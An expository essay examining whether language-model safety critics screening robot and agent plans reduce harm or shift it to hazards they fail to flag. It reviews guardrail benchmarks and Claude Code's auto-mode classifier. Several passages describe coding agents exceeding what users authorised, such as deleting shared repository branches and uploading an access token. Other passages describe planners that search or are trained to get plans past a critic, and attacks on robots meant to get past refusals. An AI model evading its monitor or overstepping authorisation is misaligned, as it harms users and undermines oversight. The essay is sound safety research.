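# Do language-model safety filters reduce harm, or move it to hazards they do not flag?

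## How a critic screens a robot's plans, and what it would mean for harm to move

A safety critic, also called a safety filter or guardrail, is a language model that reads what a robot proposes to do and can stop it. The robot may be a machine in a real kitchen or an agent in a simulated one. Another language model, the planner, turns a person's request into a list of steps, and the critic reviews that list before the robot acts on it. Some critics take in camera images as well as text.

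Developers of critics report large falls in unsafe behaviour. But according to an older argument from AI safety theory, a planner that cannot use its preferred plan may settle on a similar one that the critic does not recognise as dangerous. Part of the harm would then have moved to hazards that nobody was checking for.

### The planner and the critic

A planner builds its plans from skills the robot already has, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model breaking a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen into a sequence of such skills. Lower-level software then turns each skill into movement.

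A model can be good at planning and still produce dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports tests of 23 models with a rule-based danger check. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced a dangerous plan on 28.3%. These results support adding a second model that only checks plans for danger.

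A critic can catch only the hazards that its input reveals. The most limited critics read only the words of the request. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained one that reads the proposed action along with a picture of the scene. In their example, a plant sits on a windowsill directly above a power strip. Moving the power strip is harmless but watering the plant is not, so a critic needs both the picture and the action to recognize the hazard. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, reads the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot serves, and a statement of the robot's physical limits. The profile matters for a command like carrying hot coffee to someone's daughter, who could be a young child or an adult.

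The simplest critics only accept or reject a command, but SafeGate can also defer to a person. A language model identifies the hazards, and fixed rules turn its findings into a verdict. SafeGate rejects a command if it finds a severe hazard that no precaution can prevent, as when a robot is told to throw a knife at somebody. It defers if it lacks a fact it needs to decide, such as what is in a bottle the robot has to fetch.

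After the critic blocks a plan, the robot can stop, ask a person, or plan again. Stopping is usually safe, but Kim and colleagues describe a robot that is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. If the critic rejects the plan at that moment, the robot freezes with the pan in its grip. Asking leaves the decision to a person, who has to be there and know the answer.

Replanning is the option that matters most to whether harm moves, and systems do it in different ways. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' *SafeMind* (2025), the planner's instructions include a field that lists the mistakes in its last plan. The critic in *SafeBranch* (2026) names a type of repair: insert a missing step, replace the object, tool or place, or reconsider the whole local plan. If a plan fails its checks, SafeGate allows a set number of repairs before rejecting the task. RoboGuard, described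 in Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues' *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), interprets written safety rules for the current scene and produces a compliant plan itself.

These differences matter even when the detector stays the same. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several responses to the same alarm. Filters that changed the robot's movement as little as possible left considerably more hazard than a filter that made the robot retreat, with no measurable gain in task success. These filters correct movements rather than judge plans, so the result applies to critics only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to treat a critic's alarms as a measure of the whole machine's safety.

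### What a critic can get right and wrong

Obi and colleagues take their terms from an international standard for machine safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to a hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. Here, a harmful plan is one that would cause such harm if the robot carried it out. Most benchmarks count hazards instead of harm.

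A plan is either harmful or harmless, and the critic either blocks it or admits it, which makes four outcomes. The detection rate is the share of harmful plans that the critic blocks. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that it blocks. A harmful plan that it admits is a miss. Obi and colleagues publish all four counts for five systems on the same 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands, with a deferral counted as a block:

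| System | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, admitted (misses) | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 100 | 0 | 6 | 77 |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 100 | 0 | 40 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 100 | 0 | 73 | 10 |
| SELP (checks against formal rules) | 74 | 26 | 12 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 61 | 39 | 21 | 62 |

Three systems have a detection rate of 100%, but their false-alarm rates range from 7% to 88%. A critic that blocked everything would also detect everything, so a detection rate alone is not very informative. The ranking calls for some caution because SafeGate's inventors also wrote the benchmark, and because the test used commands, whereas a plan critic would see a list of steps.

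Newer models still have to trade missed dangers against false alarms. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to judge 500 dangerous and 500 safe household actions, each with a description of the surroundings. Gemini-3-pro caught 99.2% of the dangerous actions but passed only 77.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, caught 91.8% and passed 93.4%. Which model is the better critic depends on how many harmless plans the robot proposes for every harmful one, and on how much trouble a false alarm causes the people in the house.

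An overall detection rate can also hide a kind of danger that the critic hardly ever flags. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test for software agents in companies, defines a guardrail's residual risk as the share of risky runs in which the forbidden action still goes through, and reports it separately for each kind of risk. The same split is useful for robots. Recognised hazards are the kinds a critic usually flags, while unrecognised hazards are those it flags no more often than harmless plans, so a flag does not help identify them.

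*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested five ordinary kitchen tasks, changing only the reason given in the request, for example putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. When the request stated the harm outright, three text-reading guards flagged 92 to 98% of instructions. When it only implied the harm, two of the guards flagged none and the third flagged 6%. Human annotators still recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases. One of the two robot models in the study completed the task about 95% of the time, regardless of how the request was worded.

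### Two claims about the same block

The argument for critics is that a plan the robot never carries out injures nobody. In the counts above, critics stopped most of the harmful commands they screened. An imperfect critic is still worth having if it blocks more harm than it causes.

The claim that safety filters move harm rather than reduce it grew out of thought experiments about AI agents in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can work faster that way. The designer can penalise broken vases, but the robot could break many other things, and it may not be feasible to penalise every one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's wiki on AI alignment, predicts more generally that if designers forbid a goal-seeking system its best option, it may well choose the most similar option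 that the prohibition doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the original.

Arbital limits the prediction to systems that search for whatever serves their goal, in domains so rich that nobody can list every option close to the forbidden one. A kitchen is surely rich enough, but it is much less obvious that a language model is searching in this sense when it only writes another plan after a rejection. The argument also requires that plans serving the same goal tend to resemble each other, and that the critic flags some of them as dangerous but not others. It does not require any intent to deceive on the planner's part.

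Both claims can be true. A critic might prevent 180 harmful acts of a familiar kind and cause ten of an unfamiliar kind, leaving the household far safer than before. So the disagreement is about the size of each effect. It persists because an incident log compiled from the critic's own alarms will not contain the harms that the critic fails to flag. Using a different model as the critic has limited benefit, because models from different sources can share training data and design choices and may therefore fail in the same situations, as Kim and colleagues warn.

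### A household robot and 1,000 plans

In an invented example, a household robot's planner proposes 1,000 plans. Of these, 200 carry recognised hazards, such as running the microwave with a metal spoon inside. Another 50 carry unrecognised hazards, such as slicing salad with a knife that has just cut raw chicken. The remaining 750 are harmless. The critic blocks 90% of the plans with recognised hazards and 10% of each of the other two groups. The example assumes for now that the robot leaves a task undone when the critic blocks its plan.

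| Kind of plan | Proposed | Blocked | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised hazard | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Unrecognised hazard | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Harmless | 750 | 75 | 675 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 740 |

Overall, the critic detects 185 of the 250 harmful plans, or 74%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%. If each harmful plan does one unit of harm, the harm falls from 250 units to 65. Those 65 units are the residual harm, which is all the harm done by plans the critic admits, whether or not anyone notices it.

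The make-up of the harm has changed as well. Without the critic, unrecognised hazards accounted for 50 of 250 harmful plans, or 20%. With it, they account for 45 of 65, or 69%. Their share rose because harmful plans involving recognised hazards fell from 200 to 20, while those involving unrecognised hazards fell only from 50 to 45. Someone who read the accident reports from this household would see that most accidents now came from hazards the critic does not recognise, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the critic had pushed the robot towards them.

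The illusion that harm has moved gets stronger as the critic gets better. If the critic blocked 99% of the plans with recognised hazards, only two of those plans would remain, and the unrecognised share would reach 96%. At 100%, every remaining accident would come from an unrecognised hazard, even though the household would be safer than in any of the earlier cases. A rising share is therefore no evidence that harm has moved, because any critic that blocks recognised hazards more often than unrecognised ones will raise that share.

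Relocation means that the critic's blocking increases harm from unrecognised hazards. The baseline is 50, the number of plans with unrecognised hazards that the robot would have carried out with no critic. The relocation ratio is any rise above that baseline divided by the fall in harm from recognised hazards. If nothing replaces the plans it blocks, the critic cannot push the number above 50, because it only removes plans. This holds even if unrecognised hazards are more severe. If each does ten times the harm of a recognised one, the harm from unrecognised hazards still falls from 500 units to 450, and the total falls from 700 to 470. Blocking a plan without replacing it can add harm only when stopping is itself dangerous, as in the hot-pan case.

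Dropping the rejected plans leaves 260 of 1,000 tasks undone, including 75 whose plans were harmless. At the false-alarm rate that Farag and colleagues measured for Gemini-3-pro, about 170 harmless plans would be dropped. Few people would keep a robot that ignored a quarter of their requests, so builders have the planner try again after a rejection. The critic's rejections then lead to new plans as well as removing old ones.

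### Three sources of unseen harm

Accidents from unrecognised hazards can have quite different histories, and people who argue about critics often run them together.

Some of the harm that gets past a critic would have happened without it. Examples include the 45 plans in the household example and the implied requests in Karne and Balaji's kitchen, where the guards passed an instruction and the robot did what it would have done with no guard in place. To measure this leftover harm, someone has to examine admitted plans with an independent check, meaning a judgement that does not come from the critic, such as a simulator's built-in rules or a human audit. Such a check can show how much harm is left, but not what caused it.

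Other harm comes from the plans that replace blocked ones. Suppose the critic stops the robot from microwaving a plate with a spoon on it, and the planner then proposes a cold lunch, cut up with a knife that was used on raw chicken. If the critic approves the new plan, the household has an accident that it would not otherwise have had. In an audit, this accident looks the same as a leftover one. To tell them apart, an auditor needs a record that links each replacement to the plan it replaced, as well as runs of the same tasks in which the critic judges the plans but doesn't block any.

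Harm can also grow without being traceable to any particular block. A planner may write dozens of candidate plans and keep the one that scores best among those the critic allows, or its training may reward it for getting plans past the critic. Kim and colleagues recommend something close to the second. They want planners to learn not to propose what the safety layer will reject, which would save time and avoid many pointless refusals. But a planner can reduce its rejections either by proposing safer plans or by proposing dangers the critic does not flag, and the rejection count looks the same in both cases. Matching blocked plans to their replacements will not show which of these happened. To test the effect of search, an experimenter has to vary the number of candidates while holding the critic fixed, and measure the harm in the chosen plans. To test the effect of training, the experimenter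 has to compare the same planner before and after training, on the same tasks, with a judge of harm that played no part in the training.

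## How much recorded harm critics remove

RoboGuard, the guardrail that turns written safety rules into checks on the current scene, has the strongest result of the robot critics discussed here. In simulated trials on a wheeled robot, where attackers tried to get past the planner's own refusals, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 92.3% to 2.3%. The robot still completed every harmless task. Critics for household robots have shown smaller gains, but they face a different problem. Household accidents usually happen during ordinary tasks, and a critic that is good at stopping malicious requests may not detect a hazard such as a metal bowl in the microwave.

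### Requests meant to cause harm

RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a language model receives three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas. It also receives a description of the robot's abilities and a map of the places and objects the robot has found so far. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to influence it. From the rules and the map, the model writes constraints for the scene, such as a ban on driving to a certain spot. In one trial with a physical robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot from driving into them.

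The second stage uses ordinary software instead of a language model. It translates the planner's plan into the same formal notation as the constraints and checks it step by step. If the plan satisfies the constraints, the robot carries it out unchanged; otherwise, RoboGuard repairs it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* describes the repair as keeping as much of the plan as the constraints allow, though its published algorithm falls back on the safety constraints alone. The paper proves that the result always satisfies the constraints. This guarantee doesn't help if the language model fails to write a constraint that the scene calls for, which is what caused RoboGuard's failures. In some trials, for example, the model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

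The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as driving into a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack method. The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% is for the most effective attack they prepared without access to RoboGuard. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings raised the rate to 5.2%. The researchers then gave a real robot 35 harmful requests. Under attack, the robot carried out all of them without RoboGuard and none with it.

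When the researchers asked directly for something harmful, the planner complied only 1.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 0.2% of the time with it. Nearly all of the measured benefit is therefore protection against skilled attackers. The paper treats these attacks as a worst case, which is fair for the frequency of harmful plans. But the harm in a plan to ram a bystander is easier to recognise than the harm in many household accidents, so the result is little evidence of how RoboGuard would handle those.

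The guardrail didn't make the robot worse at harmless tasks, but it had few chances to be overcautious. There were ten such tasks for indoor settings and ten for outdoor ones, with requests like counting the chairs or finding a place to sit. The robot could only drive, look around and answer questions.

### Accidents on ordinary tasks

RoboGuard did far worse when Obi and colleagues compared it with their own system, SafeGate. It missed 39 of the 100 unsafe commands in their benchmark and allowed 28 of 30 hazardous tasks set in simulated homes. Ten of the 30 tasks combined things that were harmless separately but dangerous together. Another ten left out a fact the robot needed, and the robot could finish the last ten safely but would leave a danger behind for someone else. RoboGuard allowed every task in the last two groups.

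Part of this gap probably arises because the test had RoboGuard judge commands, whereas it was designed to check plans against a map. Even so, the same guardrail missed about 2% of the harm in one study and 93% in another. A critic's detection rate on one set of hazards may not carry over to a different set.

SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated tasks, but every one was hazardous, so this test can't show how often it blocks harmless tasks. On the larger benchmark of 230 commands, it blocked only six of the 83 harmless ones. The benchmark also includes ambiguous commands, for which the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate asked for 28.3% of these, while GPT-4o with a safety prompt asked for 91.3%. Obi and colleagues take this as a sign that SafeGate is selective and can settle many ambiguous cases by reasoning. They may be right, but the count of misses excludes ambiguous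 commands, and a robot that guesses wrongly about one could still hurt someone. The real-robot trials don't help settle this, because the paper describes their results only in words.

*SafeMind* has a much larger benchmark of 5,558 samples, each pairing an instruction with a picture. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring hot water near a dog, while others are dangerous only in the pictured scene, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. The benchmark also includes tasks whose steps are safe only in the right order, and tasks that state a safety requirement, such as adding the oil within two steps of turning on the stove.

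The paper's own system, SafeMindAgent, gives a GPT-4o planner access to 300 written safety rules. One module looks up rules relevant to the request. Another looks up rules relevant to the draft plan and the scene, and the planner then revises the plan. A final module checks the finished list of actions and sends any violations back for correction. SafeMindAgent avoided violations in 71.9% of tasks, compared with 47.4% for the safest of five other agents using the same model. It also completed more of the tasks that the researchers scored for completion, 93.8% against 87.1%.

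Those five agents differ from SafeMindAgent in more than their safety checks. The paper also includes a better comparison, which adds the modules to the same planner one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks without a violation.

| Type of task | No safety modules | Rules for the request | Rules for the plan added | Final check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instruction | 18.6 | 42.4 | 56.9 | 58.1 |
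| Dangerous scene | 37.2 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| Order of steps matters | 54.5 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| Stated safety requirement | 77.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

Only the final check is strictly a critic, since the other two modules give the planner advice and leave the decision to it. In the first two rows, the advice accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the final check adds 1.2 and 0.2 percentage points. It may have had little left to catch because it came last. When the instruction itself says what to check, the final check makes a difference of 14 points. Much of the apparent effect of screening in this study comes from telling the planner about dangers before it commits to a plan.

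If advice does so much, a builder might try a simple reminder before adding a critic. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reminders in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. Risky steps trigger conditions that the simulator then checks. For example, a robot that turns on the stove must later turn it off, and a plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it. The timing of the check matters because a robot that wipes the plate after serving the apple leaves a scene that looks safe.

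Compared with a general reminder to consider safety, an instruction to list the dangers first and plan around them raised the share of triggered conditions that the robot met by an average of 9.3 percentage points across the models, but it lowered task completion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

A critic can also supply the reminder. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to examine the objects a robot will handle, then the surroundings that could make handling them dangerous, and then to judge the risk. They passed its warnings to a planner and tested the pair on IS-Bench. The next table splits the published success rates from both studies into safe and unsafe completions, as percentages of tasks.

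| Planner and the help it received | Completed safely | Completed with a violation | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 33.8 | 47.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o, lists dangers first | 33.8 | 20.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o, receives the exact safety conditions | 67.5 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, general reminder | 42.5 | 36.3 | 21.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, lists dangers first | 52.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
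| Qwen3-VL-8B, without HomeGuard | 29.5 | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with HomeGuard's warnings | 45.7 | 28.3 | 26.1 |

Listing the dangers more than halved GPT-4o's unsafe completions but did not increase its safe ones, so in effect the robot avoided harm by leaving more tasks unfinished. Gemini-2.5-pro also became safer, with a much smaller loss of completed tasks. GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks safely when its instructions included the exact safety conditions, so its main weakness was detecting dangers rather than planning around them.

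HomeGuard's warnings, by contrast, mostly helped the planner finish tasks. Safe completions rose by 16 points, the improvement Lu and colleagues emphasise, but unsafe completions fell by less than four points. Finishing more tasks is useful, though the reduction in harm is much smaller than the headline gain. The table also leaves out violations during unfinished tasks, and because HomeGuard only gave warnings here, the test doesn't show what would happen if it could veto a plan.

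### Who counted the harm

All these results depend on somebody's list of dangers, and in several studies the critic and the scoring use the same list. The seven harmful requests used to test RoboGuard closely match its three rules. Entering a forbidden area breaks the rule about hazardous places, spying on someone breaks the privacy rule, and the other five break the rule against hurting people. A trial counts as a failure only if the attacker's request succeeds, so a repaired plan that left the robot standing where somebody would trip over it would still count as a success.

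Obi and colleagues wrote both SafeGate's initial library of hazards and the benchmark that tests it. When the language model detects a hazard that the library doesn't cover, SafeGate defers to a person. This safeguard works only if the model detects the hazard, and the benchmark is a weak test of that. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also stopped every unsafe command with only a safety prompt, so the benchmark apparently contains no hazard that a sufficiently cautious language model would miss.

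SafeMindAgent's 300 rules come from 300 tasks in the benchmark used to test it. The researchers removed those tasks before testing, but the rules still came from the same kinds of danger as the test. On tasks with dangerous instructions, the agent avoided violations in 58.6% of cases when its rules came only from tasks of that type, and in 32.4% when they came only from tasks about the order of steps. The rules therefore probably protect much less against kinds of danger they don't cover.

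The judge in *SafeMind* is GPT-4, which is related to GPT-4o, the model that writes the plans, so the two may miss some of the same hazards. A more basic limit is that, for the dangerous instructions, the judge receives one criterion, such as not putting an egg in the microwave, and must ignore all others. A plan that keeps the egg out of the microwave but leaves a knife on the edge of the counter would count as safe. *SafeMind* also reports a test on another group's benchmark, SafeAgentBench, where SafeMindAgent refused 73.3% of hazardous tasks described in detail and the best of the other agents refused 37.0%. This result is encouraging, but the test is not entirely independent, because *SafeMind* drew on SafeAgentBench, among other sources, for the examples used to generate its own tasks.

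HomeGuard has the most informative outside tests. On its creators' own benchmark of 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes, the larger version flagged 91.0% of the unsafe scenes and 13.1% of the safe ones. The model it started from, before the extra training, flagged 67.6% and 32.6%. The same process of editing photographs had produced both the benchmark and the roughly 16,000 training scenes, with no scene appearing in both. On two benchmarks from other groups, HomeGuard's detection rate was lower and its false-alarm rate roughly doubled:

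| Benchmark | Unsafe scenes flagged | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard's own | 91.0% | 13.1% |
| MSSBench | 77.6% | 25.0% |
| SafeAgentBench | 80.8% | 30.7% |

Even on its own benchmark, HomeGuard identified the right danger in 74.9% of unsafe scenes. In roughly one case in six, it flagged the scene for the wrong reason. These cases count as detections in the score, but a planner that acts on the warning would be trying to fix the wrong problem. The judge that compared HomeGuard's explanations with the correct ones was a larger model from the family HomeGuard is built on, so its grading might be lenient.

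IS-Bench comes closest to an independent check, because a simulator scores the robot's actions by fixed rules, regardless of a critic's opinion of the plan. However, GPT-4o proposed the safety principles and drafted the conditions behind those rules. People then reviewed them and removed risks that were very rare or hard to simulate. Nobody else moves around in the simulated home, so the test doesn't cover hazards such as a child walking up to a hot stove. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

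One of the benchmark's measures, the share of triggered safety conditions that a robot meets, can make robots that do very little look safe. The model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, given all the safety conditions in advance, met 100% of the triggered conditions it had to meet before a risky step, but finished fewer than 2% of its tasks. Its rate of safe completions was just as low, because that measure gives no credit for unfinished tasks.

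The main scores count only harms that were written into these tests. This omission does not necessarily favour critics, since they may also prevent unlisted harms. But relocation, as defined in the first section, would consist of unlisted harms, which these scores leave out.

### Figures from systems in use

None of these studies reports accident rates from robots in daily use. RoboGuard's and SafeGate's physical trials were experiments, *SafeMind* and IS-Bench used pictures and a simulator, and Lu and colleagues had not yet tried HomeGuard on a physical robot. Better figures exist for software agents, which can also do damage that is hard to undo. One such agent is Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. In its auto mode, a language-model classifier screens the agent's actions before they run. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default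 in Claude Code* that auto mode would be the standard setting for most individual and team subscribers.

Anthropic worries most about errors that resemble everyday accidents. It keeps an internal log of cases where an agent went further than its user intended. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

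gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's error rates for the classifier, which works in two steps. A quick filter looks at each action, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags.

| Test set | Type of error | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

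The second step removes nearly all of the false alarms, but it lets through some harmful actions that the filter had caught. The trade is understandable, because a programming assistant that stopped for one harmless action in twelve would be hard to sell. The miss rate is 17% for overeager actions, about three times the rate for artificial data leaks, which suggests that a critic's record against obvious wrongdoing is a poor guide to how well it prevents accidents. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

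A more serious problem is that the 52 cases are real actions that somebody had already identified as overeager. The much larger sample of 10,000 actions, which BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes as internal requests, yielded a false-alarm rate but no miss rate. To measure the miss rate, somebody would have had to examine the actions that the classifier allowed.

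An outside stress test produced a much worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it covered 128 scenarios based on routine maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old code branches or restarting a service. The agent took 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. A more powerful Claude model judged the actions, and people checked its verdicts. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions and missed 115 (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions. BestHub explains that the testers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. As with RoboGuard, the same screen can score very well or badly depending on which dangers the testers choose.

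The practical alternative to a classifier is often a person who approves each action, and a classifier that misses many hazards can still be much better than a tired human reviewer. In a test by Anthropic that Hyrax summarises, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests for approval.

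These studies therefore give strong evidence that critics reduce the harms researchers chose to count. Adding a critic or its warnings lowered those harms in both robot and software studies, in some tests by more than 90%. The studies did not measure other harms, so the effect on those is unknown.

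## Which hazards critics fail to recognise

A critic that detects 90% of harmful plans might miss one in ten at random, whatever the hazard. Or it might catch every fire, cut and electric shock but miss every case of contaminated food, if those cases make up a tenth of the test. A planner that switches from a fire hazard to a food hazard will always get past the second critic, while the first is as likely to block the new plan as the old one. Harm can therefore move to unflagged hazards only if the critic's misses cluster by type of hazard and it misses the same types from one scene to the next.

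Critics do worst when they have to infer the danger from an unstated purpose, a later event or something outside the picture. There is weaker evidence that they overlook whole types of injury, such as crushing or poisoning.

### Judging an action in a photograph

The EMBGuard study tests this question in the most detail. Choi and colleagues used the World Health Organization's classification of injuries and a US database of hospital reports to draw up seven categories of danger: fire, electricity, slips and falls, cuts, crushing, contamination, and toxic chemicals. They left out collisions because they expect the robot's motion software to prevent them. Five of the researchers then put together 329 real scenes, each with a photograph and a proposed action. About 40% of the scenes are in kitchens.

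They varied the hazard and the action separately, which produced four types of scene:

| Type of scene | Harmful? | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The action sets off a hazard | Yes | 75 |
| The scene has several hazards, and the action determines which one it sets off | Yes | 104 |
| The hazard is present, but the action avoids it | No | 75 |
| The action is the same, but the hazard is gone | No | 75 |

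In the earlier example of the plant above the power strip, watering the plant becomes harmless once the strip is gone. A model that reacts to the mere sight of a power strip near a plant will get the third type wrong, and one that reacts to the word "water" will get the fourth type wrong.

The best of 18 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged 58.4% of the scenes correctly. Flagging every scene would have scored 54.4%, and only three models beat that. Choi and colleagues trained two critics of their own, and the larger scored 54.3%. They call it competitive with the big commercial models, which is true, but mainly because those models did badly.

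Gemini-2.5-Pro flagged 125 of the 150 harmless scenes (83.3%), and its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 167 of the 179 harmful ones (93%). Despite this high detection rate, a flag raised the probability that a scene was dangerous only from 54% to 57%, and about a third of the few scenes it passed were dangerous. In the household with 1,000 plans, a critic with these rates would block 233 of the 250 harmful plans and 625 of the 750 harmless ones.

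People judge these scenes much more accurately than the models do. Four students judged a balanced sample of 40 photographs and were right 85.6% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 55.5% on the same sample, where guessing would score about 50%. The sample is small, but a 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

The gap was smaller on computer-generated pictures, where people scored 85.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 67.3%. One likely reason is that Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check whether each picture showed the intended hazard, and discarded the ones that failed. The remaining pictures therefore showed hazards that a model could find when told what to look for. Hazards in real kitchens aren't selected this way, so a critic's score on generated pictures probably overstates how well the critic would recognise them.

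### Missed, or given the wrong name

Choi and colleagues also report that models favour hazards visible at a glance, such as fire, electricity, slips and cuts, and under-detect crushing, contamination and chemical exposure, which take some reasoning about causes or time. This explanation is plausible, since a chopping board that held raw chicken an hour ago may look just like a clean one.

These three subtle categories account for 66 of the 179 harmful scenes. If critics let them through, harm could move there. But the paper's evidence is mainly about which category a model names, and it shows that models often name a conspicuous danger when the true one is subtle. A model that mistakes a contamination risk for a fire risk has still flagged the scene, and a critic would still block the plan. The paper's text and tables give no miss rate for each category, so they show that models mislabel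 subtle hazards, but not that critics fail to flag them. Planners that received the wrong diagnosis did, however, choose a suitable precaution less often.

Gemini-2.5-Pro missed only about 12 harmful scenes. Even if all 12 belonged to the three subtle categories, it would have flagged about 54 of the 66 scenes in those categories, or 82%. But it flagged harmless scenes at almost the same rate, so in that worst case its flags would not distinguish subtle dangers from harmless scenes. Those dangers would count as unrecognised even though the critic blocked most of them.

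A critic that flags nearly every plan may catch some dangers it doesn't recognise. If it is then adjusted to flag fewer plans, those dangers would start to get through along with the harmless plans. A high detection rate can therefore hide a blind spot until the critic becomes selective enough to be useful.

### Injury reports, robot limits and videos

Two benchmarks from Google DeepMind start from real accidents. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used reports from about 100 US emergency departments, which record some 500,000 injuries a year. A typical report describes a 56-year-old woman who cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. A language model turned such reports into short scenarios and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. The team adjusted the mix so that the most common injuries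 didn't dominate.

On this benchmark, called ASIMOV, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time, but some of the questions were easy. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the proposed action is to forget to use the guard. The wording almost reveals the answer, and a robot's plan would be unlikely to include such a step.

The second version avoids actions that are obviously safe or reckless. It also separately tests two skills that a critic needs. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) first asked models which injury was most likely in a written scenario, and then how a particular action would change the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on the first question. The top models reached 74% on the second, and 66% when they had to say how severe the most likely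 injury would be after the action. Models can evidently identify a dangerous situation without being able to tell whether a proposed step makes it worse, which a plan critic has to do.

The same models recognised fewer dangers in videos than in text. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell much less. A model may correctly answer that a grandmother's pills can poison a toddler, yet fail to identify the pill in the child's mouth in a video. The videos showed a separate set of scenarios, so part of the gap may be because those scenarios were harder.

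A third part of the benchmark points towards scattered errors. Jindal and colleagues gave models a picture and a statement of a robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift, and had them point to objects the robot could safely handle. Even the best of the models they compared pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% of the 164 tasks. The researchers conclude from a breakdown by type of limit that the models are weakest on the shape and type of the robot's gripper. But the figures in that breakdown run from about 11% to 26%, too low to be violation rates for models that failed at least 38.6% of the time overall. They appear to be each type's share of all violations, and those shares are close to how often each type came up in the test:

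| Type of limit | Share of tasks | Share of Claude Opus 4.1's violations | Share of GPT-5's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper shape and type | 22.6% | 26.1% | 20.0% |
| Material of the object | 18.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Common-sense physics | 15.9% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Safety and special conditions | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.3% |

On this reading, gripper limits produced many errors mostly because many tasks involved grippers. The models chose objects rather than reviewing a plan, so a critic's errors might follow a different pattern. Still, a high failure count alone does not establish a blind spot, since it may reflect the number of tasks.

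In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models as monitors that watch a robot while it acts. Their 438 videos, some from a simulator and some from a video generator, all show a household robot doing something dangerous. GPT-5.1 raised an alarm in 75% of them. The researchers sorted the dangers into visible ones, ones that depend on a physical property such as heat or weight, and hidden ones that require the viewer to predict what will happen. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to overlooked objects and poor reasoning. On the hidden dangers, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had a reasoning failure rate of 45.6%.

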